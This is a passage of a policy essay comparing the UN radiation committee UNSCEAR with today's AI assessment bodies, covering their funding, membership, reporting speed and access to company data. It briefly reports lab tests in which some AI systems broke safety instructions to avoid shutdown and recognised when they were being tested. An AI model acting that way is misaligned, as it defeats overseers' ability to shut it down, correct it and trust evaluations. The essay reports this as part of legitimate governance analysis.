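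Shared standards make outside measurements more useful. When two laboratories analyse parts of the same sample, any difference between their results must come from their methods or from chance. Once they have corrected for method, they can tell whether two countries really received different amounts of fallout. Lall had difficulty telling this from the strontium figures. A government that submitted false readings would also risk exposure, because neighbouring countries with similar rainfall should have similar readings.

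These checks work only for some facts.

| Fact | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Date and type of an atmospheric test | Air filters downwind, within weeks or months |
| Strontium-90 in the world's soil and milk | Samples from many countries |
| Long-lived contamination around a secret plant | Permission to take soil samples, even decades later |
| A person's dose from outside the body, if fairly large | A tooth or a blood sample |
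| Iodine-131 in a child's thyroid | A detector at the child's neck within weeks |
| How common a disease was before an accident | Medical records from that time |
| What officials knew when they made a decision | Their files or their testimony |

Outsiders can detect fallout by sampling the air, but they have no similar way to find out what is in medical records, officials' files or the test results that AI companies keep to themselves. To learn what the records and files contain, they have to wait for a government to release them, a witness to talk or an archive to open.

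Doses to people are sometimes easier to recover. Radiation leaves lasting changes in tooth enamel, and some damage to chromosomes in blood cells persists for years, so a laboratory can estimate a fairly large dose long afterwards if the person agrees. Neither method gives a good measure of iodine-131 in the thyroid, so nobody can now replace the measurements that officials did not make in Fukushima.

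## Low profile and slow reports as a source of authority

Even when governments provide their data, the committee takes years to publish an assessment. It meets once a year, normally for a week in Vienna, and the public hears little from it in between. In May 2024, the UN Information Service announced that the committee had approved two reports, but the full texts did not come out until 2025.

### One session a year

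Since 1958 the committee has published reports with full scientific annexes at intervals of one to five years. It returns to any one subject much less often. Its 2025 review of cancer updates one from 2006, and its 2024 review of public exposure updates one from 2008. The first volumes of the 2006 and 2008 reports came out in 2008 and 2010, two years after the dates in their titles.

The dates below come from UNSCEAR and from the UN's internal auditors, OIOS.

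| Review | Agreed | Target | Approved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cancers after radiotherapy | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Public exposure | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Radiation and cancer | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 | Not by March 2026 |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Not by March 2026 |

The secretariat gave the auditors several reasons for the delays. The committee was late with its own contributions, the experts needed more time for complicated data, and there were too few staff. The literature also keeps growing, and the committee now uses more formal methods to judge it.

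The secretariat has eight posts, four professional and four administrative. Its approved budget for 2025 was $1,193,800, about 83 per cent of it for staff. The UN's whole regular budget for 2026 is almost 2,900 times as large, at $3.45 billion, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026* (2025). The secretariat spent only $101,177 on consultants and printing in 2024 and 2025 combined. The group that reviewed second cancers had 37 experts from 17 countries, so employers must have donated most of the experts' time.

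### How obscurity could protect authority

UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation* reported that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, joked at the committee's fiftieth anniversary that UNSCEAR was probably one of the world's least understood acronyms. This obscurity arguably helps the committee. Politicians have little reason to fight over a document their voters have never heard of. A committee that takes six years over a review has time to find its mistakes before anyone else does. And if only specialists can follow the prose, most of the people who judge the work will understand it.

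The committee's history gives the first point some support. Its members fought hardest in 1958, over a report that had worldwide attention. Henry Cabot Lodge feared that report because the UN's name would draw attention to facts that were already familiar. In 2025 the members approved unwelcome findings about low doses without a comparable dispute.

Slow work has also spared the committee some embarrassment. It produced its 2013 report on Fukushima quickly by its standards, and later cut the estimated doses from food at least tenfold. A report after six months would probably have needed even larger corrections. A technical format also makes corrections easier. In 2024 the committee raised its estimate of the average dose from natural sources from 2.4 to about 3.0 millisieverts a year. It explained that people were not necessarily receiving more radiation, since its radon data now covered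 more than 60 per cent of the world's population, up from less than 40 per cent. The same change could have looked like an alarming rise of a quarter if it had been announced in a press release.

But slow reporting can leave an error in place. Many people used the figure of 2.4 for years after better measurements existed. Difficult prose also doesn't confine a subject to experts when the public cares about it. Journalists and campaigners summarize the findings themselves and turn "no discernible increase" into "no effect".

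Chernobyl and Fukushima are the best tests of the argument, because both brought the committee publicity it could not avoid. Critics attacked its reports, some fiercely, but no member government quit over them, and international agencies kept using the committee's findings in their safety standards. At the anniversary, the IAEA's Werner Burkart said that these findings were a basis for the agency's own work. The agencies' continued use of the reports is stronger evidence than his remark, since speakers at anniversaries tend to be complimentary. The committee's standing with governments therefore depends on more than its low profile. It may owe as much to the membership of rival states and to the committee's lack of power over limits.

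### A strategy or a shortage of money

The committee's strategic plans suggest that its obscurity was not a choice. One of its long-term aims is to present its work in a way that "attracts readers without compromising scientific rigour and integrity". Its outreach strategy for 2025 to 2029 includes the general public, students and the media among its audiences. A booklet for general readers is available in 16 languages, and in 2024 the committee asked for a new edition in time for its seventieth anniversary.

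A year later the secretariat proposed a smaller outreach plan because it did not have the staff for the full one, as UNSCEAR's *联合国原子辐射影响问题科学委员会的报告* (2025) records. The committee accepted the cut. At least in recent years, its low profile has been partly due to a lack of resources.

Some of the committee's restraint is deliberate, however. When Ukraine proposed a white paper for the fortieth anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, the chair invited members to help with it but stressed that it would not be a committee publication. The committee had also declined to estimate Chernobyl's death toll, the number most likely to make headlines. It seems to want more readers, as long as it controls what appears under its name.

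### The funding crisis of 2002

A low profile also makes a committee's budget easy to cut. Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002) reported that the committee had $674,000 for 2002 and 2003 together, about half as much as a decade earlier. Funding for consultants' travel and fees had dropped from $180,000 to $52,000 by 2000–01, and the UN then halved that to about $26,000. The committee cancelled its 2002 session. Norman Gentner, its scientific secretary, said that the consultants "get a pittance" and that it had become impossible to function.

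Gentner put the cuts down to savings across the UN. The committee had been especially vulnerable because it had no secretary when the UN negotiated the budget. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), its host since 1976, was a weak advocate. People who knew the relationship described it in terms ranging from "neutral" to "a divorce would help".

Poland's representative, Zbigniew Jaworowski, suspected that the UN was punishing the committee for stating in 2000 that it had found practically no harm from radiation among the population exposed after Chernobyl. (He overstated the finding, since the same report linked many thyroid cancers to radiation.) The timing makes this unlikely. Most of the fall in consultants' money came in the 2000–01 budget, which the UN would normally have adopted before the period began, and the report came out later. Only the last cut, of about $26,000, could have been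 a response to the report, and general savings explain that cut just as well.

The committee had no public following, so it relied on governments to defend it. Brazil, whose scientist Joyce Lipsztein chaired the committee, planned to raise the matter at the General Assembly in October 2002. Lipsztein said that letting the committee lapse would be like not buying insurance. The committee survived, and IAEA's *UNSCEAR* shows it preparing for its 54th session in 2006, with its next major review due the following year. Money was still short, and Blix used the anniversary to ask for a well-staffed secretariat. The Assembly then asked for a trust fund, and UNEP opened one in May 2007 to take voluntary contributions from member states. The fund gave the committee another source of income but left part of its work dependent on donations.

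### The first weeks after an accident

The committee has least to offer in an emergency, when people most urgently need advice about radiation. After Chernobyl, families across Europe had to decide within days whether their children could drink fresh milk, but the committee's report came out two years later. In the meantime, the West German federal government allowed 500 becquerels of iodine-131 per litre of milk, while the state of Hesse allowed 20.

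The same thing happened after Fukushima. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, but the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. Residents had to choose between official statements, foreign governments' advice, news reports and readings from volunteers' Geiger counters. When the committee decided in May 2011 to assess the accident, at most about 1 per cent of the iodine-131 remained. By the time its findings reached the General Assembly, people had been deciding where to live and what to eat for two and a half years.

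The committee's mandate does not include emergency advice, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. An early statement might also have damaged its reputation. The World Health Organization reported first, with thyroid doses well above the committee's later estimates. But the slow schedule hurt the science. An authoritative request in the first two weeks to measure more children's thyroids could have produced data that nobody can now recover.

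The General Assembly has encouraged UNSCEAR to prepare for unplanned work after nuclear accidents, including accidents during military operations or natural disasters. In 2025 the committee replied that uncertainty about staff threatened its ability to do this. On 5 December that year, the Assembly stressed the need for adequate, assured and predictable funding in *原子辐射的影响* (2025). A United Nations resolution of 2020 had used almost the same words, so the committee has obtained the Assembly's support more easily than the money.

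### The committee's recent work and current programme

The committee still produces substantial science. Its 2024 review of radiotherapy found that 5 to 15 per cent of cancer survivors may develop a second, unrelated cancer, but that radiotherapy probably causes only a small proportion of these. The committee advised patients not to refuse treatment because of this risk alone.

The 2025 review of heart and circulatory disease estimated that, in workers exposed over many years, coronary heart disease rose by 14 per cent per gray and diseases of the brain's blood vessels, such as stroke, by 39 per cent. The committee saw no sign of a threshold for heart disease, although the estimate depended on including the workers at Mayak. The estimate for the brain's blood vessels stayed stable when the committee left out groups with higher average doses. Below 0.1 gray, radiation would account for less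 than 5 per cent of cases, but these diseases are so common that even a small proportional increase could affect many people.

The programme for 2025 to 2029 depends heavily on whether the secretariat has enough staff:

- The review of effects on the nervous system, due in 2027, will take two years longer.
- A review of effects on the eye was the only new one the committee planned to start in 2025.
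- A worldwide survey of medical exposure was due to begin in 2026, and a full review in 2027.
- The committee put off deciding when to study the immune system and wildlife until its 2026 session.
- An overview of health effects other than cancer should start by 2029.

The postponement of the session planned for May 2026 therefore held up decisions about future reviews as well as the discussion of current ones.

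### Budget cuts and an acting head

The committee's approved budget for 2025 was about three and a half times its annual budget in 2002–03, before adjusting for inflation. This time, the UN has not had the cash to spend what it approved. Member states owed it a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, admitted that vacancies did not reflect priorities. Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025) reported that people had left and the UN had no money to replace them. For 2026 the General Assembly largely accepted his proposal to cut the UN's budget by 15 per cent and its staff by nearly 19 per cent.

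A general hiring freeze can severely weaken a secretariat of eight. The Assembly had approved two new posts for 2024, a data analyst and a programme assistant. UNEP chose candidates for both, but the freeze that began in March 2025 stopped them from starting. The committee used its trust fund to pay for temporary staff instead. The fund shrank from $345,064 at the start of 2024 to $3,651 by the end of March 2026, and the last two people it paid for left in January and May 2026. With four of the eight regular posts vacant and one person on long sick leave, only three regular staff were at work in March 2026.

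The committee's elected officers had expected this. In May 2025 they wrote to UNEP about a "crisis" in the secretariat, and then to the UN's Controller, who oversees its budget. They objected to UNEP's plan to appoint an interim Secretary just before the annual session. They understood that the person had no background in radiation science, and they wanted the money used for the two frozen posts. Representatives of fourteen countries, including China, France, Iran and Ukraine, also signed the second letter. Few subjects in 2025 could have united those four governments' appointees, so their agreement is some evidence that a quiet technical body can stay out of its members' quarrels. But the letter did not lift the freeze, and UNEP went ahead with the appointment. Seventeen member states, including Russia and the United States, paid for their own delegates' travel so that the June session could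 take place.

At that session UNEP's deputy head, Elizabeth Mrema, told the delegates that UNEP's chief scientist would soon take charge of the secretariat. She presented this as a chance to raise the committee's profile and tie its work more closely to UNEP's. The committee objected to the prospect of serving UNEP's programme, not to the publicity. It reports to the General Assembly, and it asked the Assembly to have the Secretary-General review whether UNEP was still the right host.

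The dispute is unresolved. The Secretary left in February 2026, and in August the deputy was running the secretariat. UNEP's *Secretary of UNSCEAR*, a notice for a temporary replacement, specified a degree in radiation sciences and at least fifteen years' experience, which addressed the committee's main complaint about the earlier appointment. It also placed the job under UNEP's chief scientist, as Mrema had announced. The auditors found that many parts of a 1977 memorandum on the relationship were out of date and a 2018 memorandum listing UNEP's services was too general to establish who was responsible for what. UNEP has agreed to write a clearer document by early 2028.

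## How today's AI panels are built

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence. Two related efforts already existed: the International AI Safety Report, which a group of governments commissioned in 2023, and a network of national institutes that test AI models. None of the three can make binding rules. They differ mainly in how much influence governments have over who takes part and what the reports say.

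### Forty members who speak for themselves

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence 40 members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, whereas UNSCEAR's delegates represent their governments. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. Governments can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only has to give their nominations "due consideration". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose interests that could affect their impartiality.

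More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The people António Guterres picked come from 37 countries, according to a list from the policy institute IISD. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and Russia has one. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but Americans and Chinese hold only a tenth of the seats.

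The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, the Inquirer reported. Of the UN's 193 member states, 72 cast no vote.

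The American delegate called the panel and the meetings it reports to a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and warned the UN not to regulate or stifle new technology. The panel has no power to regulate, so the objection was to where a UN role in AI might lead. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Such links would be normal for an UNSCEAR delegate, but they are a possible conflict of interest for a member of a panel of independent experts.

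Negotiators disagreed about how independent the members should be from governments. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more influence over nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed this. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

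### Limits and money

The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter briefs on single topics. It cannot cover military uses, which rules out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological risks where they concern the military. UNSCEAR, by contrast, has always covered fallout from weapons.

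The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. The secretariat has to rely on existing UN resources and voluntary gifts, which donors must disclose. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and says it could not have done its work without them. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies, but the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

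The panel's future is also less secure than UNSCEAR's. In 2027 the Assembly will review the wider agreement on digital technology that led to the panel, and it may then decide whether to continue the panel.

### The first report

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026. They elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. On 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, they released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). UNSCEAR released its first full report more than two years after its first session.

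The panel worked quickly because it had to report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's main finding is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become roughly three to eight times as long in a year.

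The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will obey their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognizing tests, which makes the tests less reliable. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it.

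The panel declined to draw confident conclusions about whether AI's gains on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, how AI will change employment, or how much it raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. It also found little evidence on whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work.

The members handled disagreement by publishing what they call a "broad consensus", which no member has to endorse in every detail. This let them finish in four months, but readers cannot tell who disagreed with what. UNSCEAR's 1958 report, by contrast, includes the Soviet dissent. In February Britain had urged the new members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it. Oweke points out that the founding resolution contains no such rules because governments could not agree on them, so the panel has to write its own.

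Like UNSCEAR, the panel has no right to demand data. Its bibliography includes academic papers and studies by independent evaluators, but also Anthropic's technical reports and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The panel relies heavily on what these companies choose to publish about what happens inside them.

Governments could also supply evidence. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* suggests that the panel start with a worldwide review and add national assessments later. One option is for each country to assess its own risks and report them to the UN, much as states report epidemic risks to the World Health Organization. National bodies know local conditions best, but their reports would vary in quality and might arrive late or incomplete, a problem UNSCEAR has faced since 1955.

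### Washington, Beijing and other readers

The United States opposed a UN role in governing AI before the panel had published a report. In September 2025 it was alone in pushing back against the UN's plans, while China supported a global framework, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Eight days after the vote on the panel's members, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June the administration still opposed developing AI frameworks through international bodies but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). These statements concern who should govern AI and don't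 show whether American officials dispute any of the panel's findings.

The reception in China was friendlier. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the release at length in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) and quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI. Within days, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Neither is an official verdict, but a state agency would hardly have covered the report so neutrally if Beijing had wanted to discredit it. China's main request in February had been that the panel treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI, as a core issue, and the report discusses it at some length.

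The United States and China are also building their own groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring economic growth through AI.

Specialists at a Brookings discussion in July were mostly positive about the Geneva meeting. Several thought the panel had moved the UN's debate beyond capacity-building to safety, though others found the talks abstract. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the main result as a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing initiatives.

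Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel more sharply for defining AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio considers this a political choice that only looks neutral, because it obscures who is responsible for harm. As Salvaggio notes, the panel acknowledges elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, so the fault lies more in the definition than in the findings.

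### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023 commissioned a separate assessment of general-purpose AI. Bengio (2026) reports in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one member of the assessment's advisory panel. More than 100 independent experts, chaired by Bengio, contributed to the text and had full discretion over its content. Unlike a delegation on UNSCEAR, a government's nominee can therefore object to a sentence but not block it.

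Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, published the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025. The second came out on 3 February 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026). The interim edition gives the chair ultimate responsibility. Because one person is responsible, the writers do not all have to agree and can describe opposing views side by side, as they did in the interim edition on whether people might lose control of advanced AI.

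Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that the safety report and the UN panel's report overlap considerably. Both cover biological risks, cyberattacks, deepfake harassment, disruption to jobs and effects on personal autonomy, and both find gaps in the methods for measuring and reducing risks before companies release a system. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent reports, because Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the safety report for several of its points, including the evidence dilemma. The Chernobyl Forum's agreement with UNSCEAR had the same weakness.

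The safety report may have had some influence in China. According to participants in the Brookings discussion, Chinese AI law now uses the report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

### The network of national institutes

National AI safety and security institutes can test models themselves, which neither report's writers can do, but the institutes still need the developers' permission. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, to evaluate their models before release.

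Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of such institutes in November 2024. The United States, Britain and Japan were among the founders, but China was not. The members compare methods and run joint tests. They have found that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation can change the result. The network does not adopt a common assessment of AI's dangers, so its members do not have to agree on a text, and each institute is responsible for its own results. The UN panel lists the network among several forums it considers useful but "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

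Individual institutes can be blunt. On 29 November 2026 the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They also found "significant limitations" in today's methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

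### The four bodies compared

| | UNSCEAR | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | The Assembly chooses states, which choose their scientists | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints | The chair leads the writers; governments and organizations nominate advisers | Each government runs its own institute |
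| Whom they speak for | Their governments | Themselves | The writers speak for themselves | Their institutes |
| What they may say | Levels and effects of radiation, but no dose limits | Opportunities, risks and impacts, but no prescriptions and nothing military | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Methods and results of tests |
| Whose data they use | Governments' submissions and published studies | Published research, some of it from AI companies | Published research | Their own tests, with companies' permission |
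| How often they report | A short report each year, and full ones every one to five years | Every year, with extra briefs | Three editions in under two years | No fixed schedule |
| How they handle disagreement | Consensus among delegations | Broad consensus, without endorsement of every point | The writers decide, and the chair is responsible | Each institute keeps its own conclusions |

UNSCEAR is the only one of the four whose conclusions need the agreement of scientists representing governments. The two Americans on the UN's AI panel could accept its entire report without committing the US government to anything.

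### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham wants governments to go beyond assessment. In September 2026 he promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI, and presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He gave details on 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, would have four aims:

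- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The independent experts' work would be closest to that of the existing panels, but the announcement leaves open who would appoint them and what information they could see. Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It would then both assess the danger and help write the rules, tasks that governments kept separate for radiation.

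The compact is still a proposal. Burnham hopes to conclude it during Britain's G20 presidency, and the group's leaders are due to meet in Manchester in 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026). Before then, the UN panel is to publish its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May (date from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Burnham will need the consent of an American administration that opposed global AI standards as recently as June.

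## Which parts of the design could work for AI

At least two policy papers have considered UNSCEAR as a model for AI, and they disagree. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, call UNSCEAR a "foundational template" for later expert bodies. They attribute its authority to its founding by the General Assembly, its place in the UN's regular budget and the separation of assessment from enforcement. They also list drawbacks, namely that it relies on other bodies to act on its findings, most states have no seat, and it can be slow to take up new problems. They praise its stable funding too generously, given the cuts of 2002 and the hiring freeze of 2025.

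*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford institute, argues that the UNSCEAR model "would work less well for AI". It reasons that AI changes quickly while radiation science is fairly stable, that AI affects economies and security while UNSCEAR stays away from economics and safety standards, and that AI needs attention from every country while UNSCEAR has only 31 members. Governments have a larger role in UNSCEAR than the paper suggests. It says they review drafts without approving them, which is true of foreign ministries, but the delegates who approve each report represent their governments. The paper still treats UNSCEAR as a fallback model that the UN could follow if it ever ran an independent report on advanced AI.

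Neither paper tests UNSCEAR's features one at a time against its record. The comparison below is therefore an inference from that record, not a published proposal.

### Scientists whom governments choose

Nomination by governments worked for radiation because a government would believe its own scientist when it would have dismissed a foreign one. For this to help, the scientists had to share methods and know what their governments knew. In the 1950s governments owned the bombs and most of the monitoring stations, so a delegate from an atomic energy agency could be well informed.

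American and Chinese AI researchers read many of the same papers and use similar methods, so AI largely meets the first condition. It mostly fails the second, because a government scientist may know little about a company's unreleased models, while a delegate from the company would be judging their own employer's product. UNSCEAR had a similar problem with delegates from nuclear agencies, but those agencies at least answered to the governments that sent the delegates.

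Government nomination would still add a constraint that the UN's AI panel lacks, because the US government would find it awkward to disown findings its own delegate had signed. It would also know that a panel working by consensus could not easily adopt a finding over its objection, which might appeal to a government that voted against the panel's membership. But the US objected to the UN having any role in AI, and a better way of choosing scientists would not resolve that objection.

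### Assessment without rules

Separating assessment from rule-making is the easiest feature to copy, and the UN's AI panel already does it. The separation protected UNSCEAR only because ICRP recommended exposure limits and national regulators set them. Some countries have AI regulators, but there is no equivalent of ICRP whose advice most of them follow, so a sound assessment of AI might have no obvious user.

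The separation would also weaken if rules used the same quantity as the assessment. Companies' safety policies already do this to some extent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

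White (2026) reports in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laws to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Under such a law, an international finding that AI had doubled the speed of research at one company would be close to a ruling that the company had broken the limit, so governments would have a strong reason to pressure their delegates. UNSCEAR mostly avoids this pressure because it reports the doses of whole populations and the harm per sievert, and regulators decide whether a particular plant has exceeded its limit. An AI body could report on the industry as a whole and leave individual companies to inspectors.

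### Civil and military AI

A single mandate covering bombs, reactors and hospitals made sense because the committee could add up the doses from every source. The committee also had evidence about weapons tests, because fallout crossed borders whether or not the testing powers wanted it to.

Civilian and military uses of AI similarly overlap. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can find it for the hospital's engineers, a criminal or an army. The UN panel may not cover military uses, but anyone who studies what general-purpose models can do is also studying much of what armed forces could do with them.

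AI lacks the other conditions. Harms such as cyberattacks and lost jobs have no common unit, so a panel could not add them together as the committee adds radiation doses. Military AI systems also leave no debris for other countries to collect. A panel whose mandate included armed forces' own systems would have little evidence to work with, and the major powers might refuse to take part. It would be more practical to assess general-purpose models, whoever uses them, and to exclude weapons.

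### Years or months

UNSCEAR can spend eight years on a cancer review because the effects of radiation don't change. A dose of 0.1 gray is as harmful now as it was in 1945, so each new decade of data on the bomb survivors adds to the earlier data.

AI plainly fails this condition. UNSCEAR took about two years over its first report on Fukushima. If the software tasks that leading systems can complete keep doubling in length every four to seven months, as in the study the UN panel cites, they would become 11 to 64 times as long in 24 months:

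2^(24 ÷ 7) ≈ 11, and 2^(24 ÷ 4) = 64

The UN panel took four months to produce its first report. In that time, the tasks AI systems can complete would become 1.5 to 2 times as long. Even a report produced that quickly is somewhat out of date when it appears, but it still describes recognizably the same systems.

Velasco and colleagues therefore favour annual reports supplemented by short studies of single topics. But a slower body suits some questions about AI, such as how automation affects wages, how often chatbots harm their users and what makes a test fair, because five years of data on these are much better than five months. A panel could cover them in long reviews like UNSCEAR's and issue brief updates on capabilities, as long as readers expected the updates to need correcting, as UNSCEAR's first dose estimates for Fukushima did.

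### What outsiders can measure

Reliance on disclosed data was already the weakest part of UNSCEAR's design, as the Soviet silence about Mayak showed. It worked tolerably well for fallout because other countries could check the figures with their own instruments and had agreed on units, such as the gray.

AI has no standard unit like those used to measure radiation. Evaluators give models sets of test tasks, called benchmarks, and combine the scores into an index. The result depends on which tasks they pick, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Outsiders can test a model once its developer releases it, but the newest models are available only inside the companies that build them.

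Leaving out internal models can change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks that argument fails when the internal models are included.

Companies also choose which of their findings to publish. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from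 one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers the impression of a smaller speed-up than the private report would have. METR could see the difference only because it had both versions.

Rivals in AI have further reasons for secrecy. An atmospheric nuclear test was hard to hide, and in 1958 both superpowers could use an agreed figure for fallout. A country that leads in AI might hide how fast it is moving so that others don't hurry to catch up, and a country that has fallen behind might hide that too. A full account of why one company's research has sped up would also show its competitors how to do the same.

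In the 1950s governments could fairly safely share figures for strontium in milk because the strontium came from many tests at once. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an average over several companies, but few companies work at the frontier. If three of them contributed to a published average, each could use its own figure to work out the average of the other two.

Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect companies' data, then filter, aggregate and anonymize it before publication. Reporting requirements or legal protection for disclosure could give companies a reason to supply accurate figures. Anthropic already does something similar voluntarily. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions, because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could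 help malicious actors.

Methods are easier to share than results. A model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could serve the same purpose as the standard samples of strontium-90 that the United States once sent abroad. Laboratories in Beijing and Washington could run the same test on identical copies, and any difference in results would come from their procedures or from chance. Under its 1955 resolution, UNSCEAR was to recommend uniform procedures for measurement, and this modest task may suit rival AI powers better than anything else in the resolution. Uniform procedures would give governments a common way to describe whatever was disclosed, though they would not reveal what companies keep private.

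### Fifteen states and one question

Suppose fifteen states, including the United States and China, create an AI body modeled on UNSCEAR. Each state sends scientists, the body adopts its findings by consensus, and it has no power to demand data. The members ask how much AI is speeding up AI research.

They would begin with what companies publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. This is a striking figure but a poor measure of research speed. Suppose that coding used to take half of researchers' time and now takes an eighth as long, while everything else takes as long as before:

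speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

Eight times as much code would then mean less than twice as much research, and even less if much of the extra code is unnecessary.

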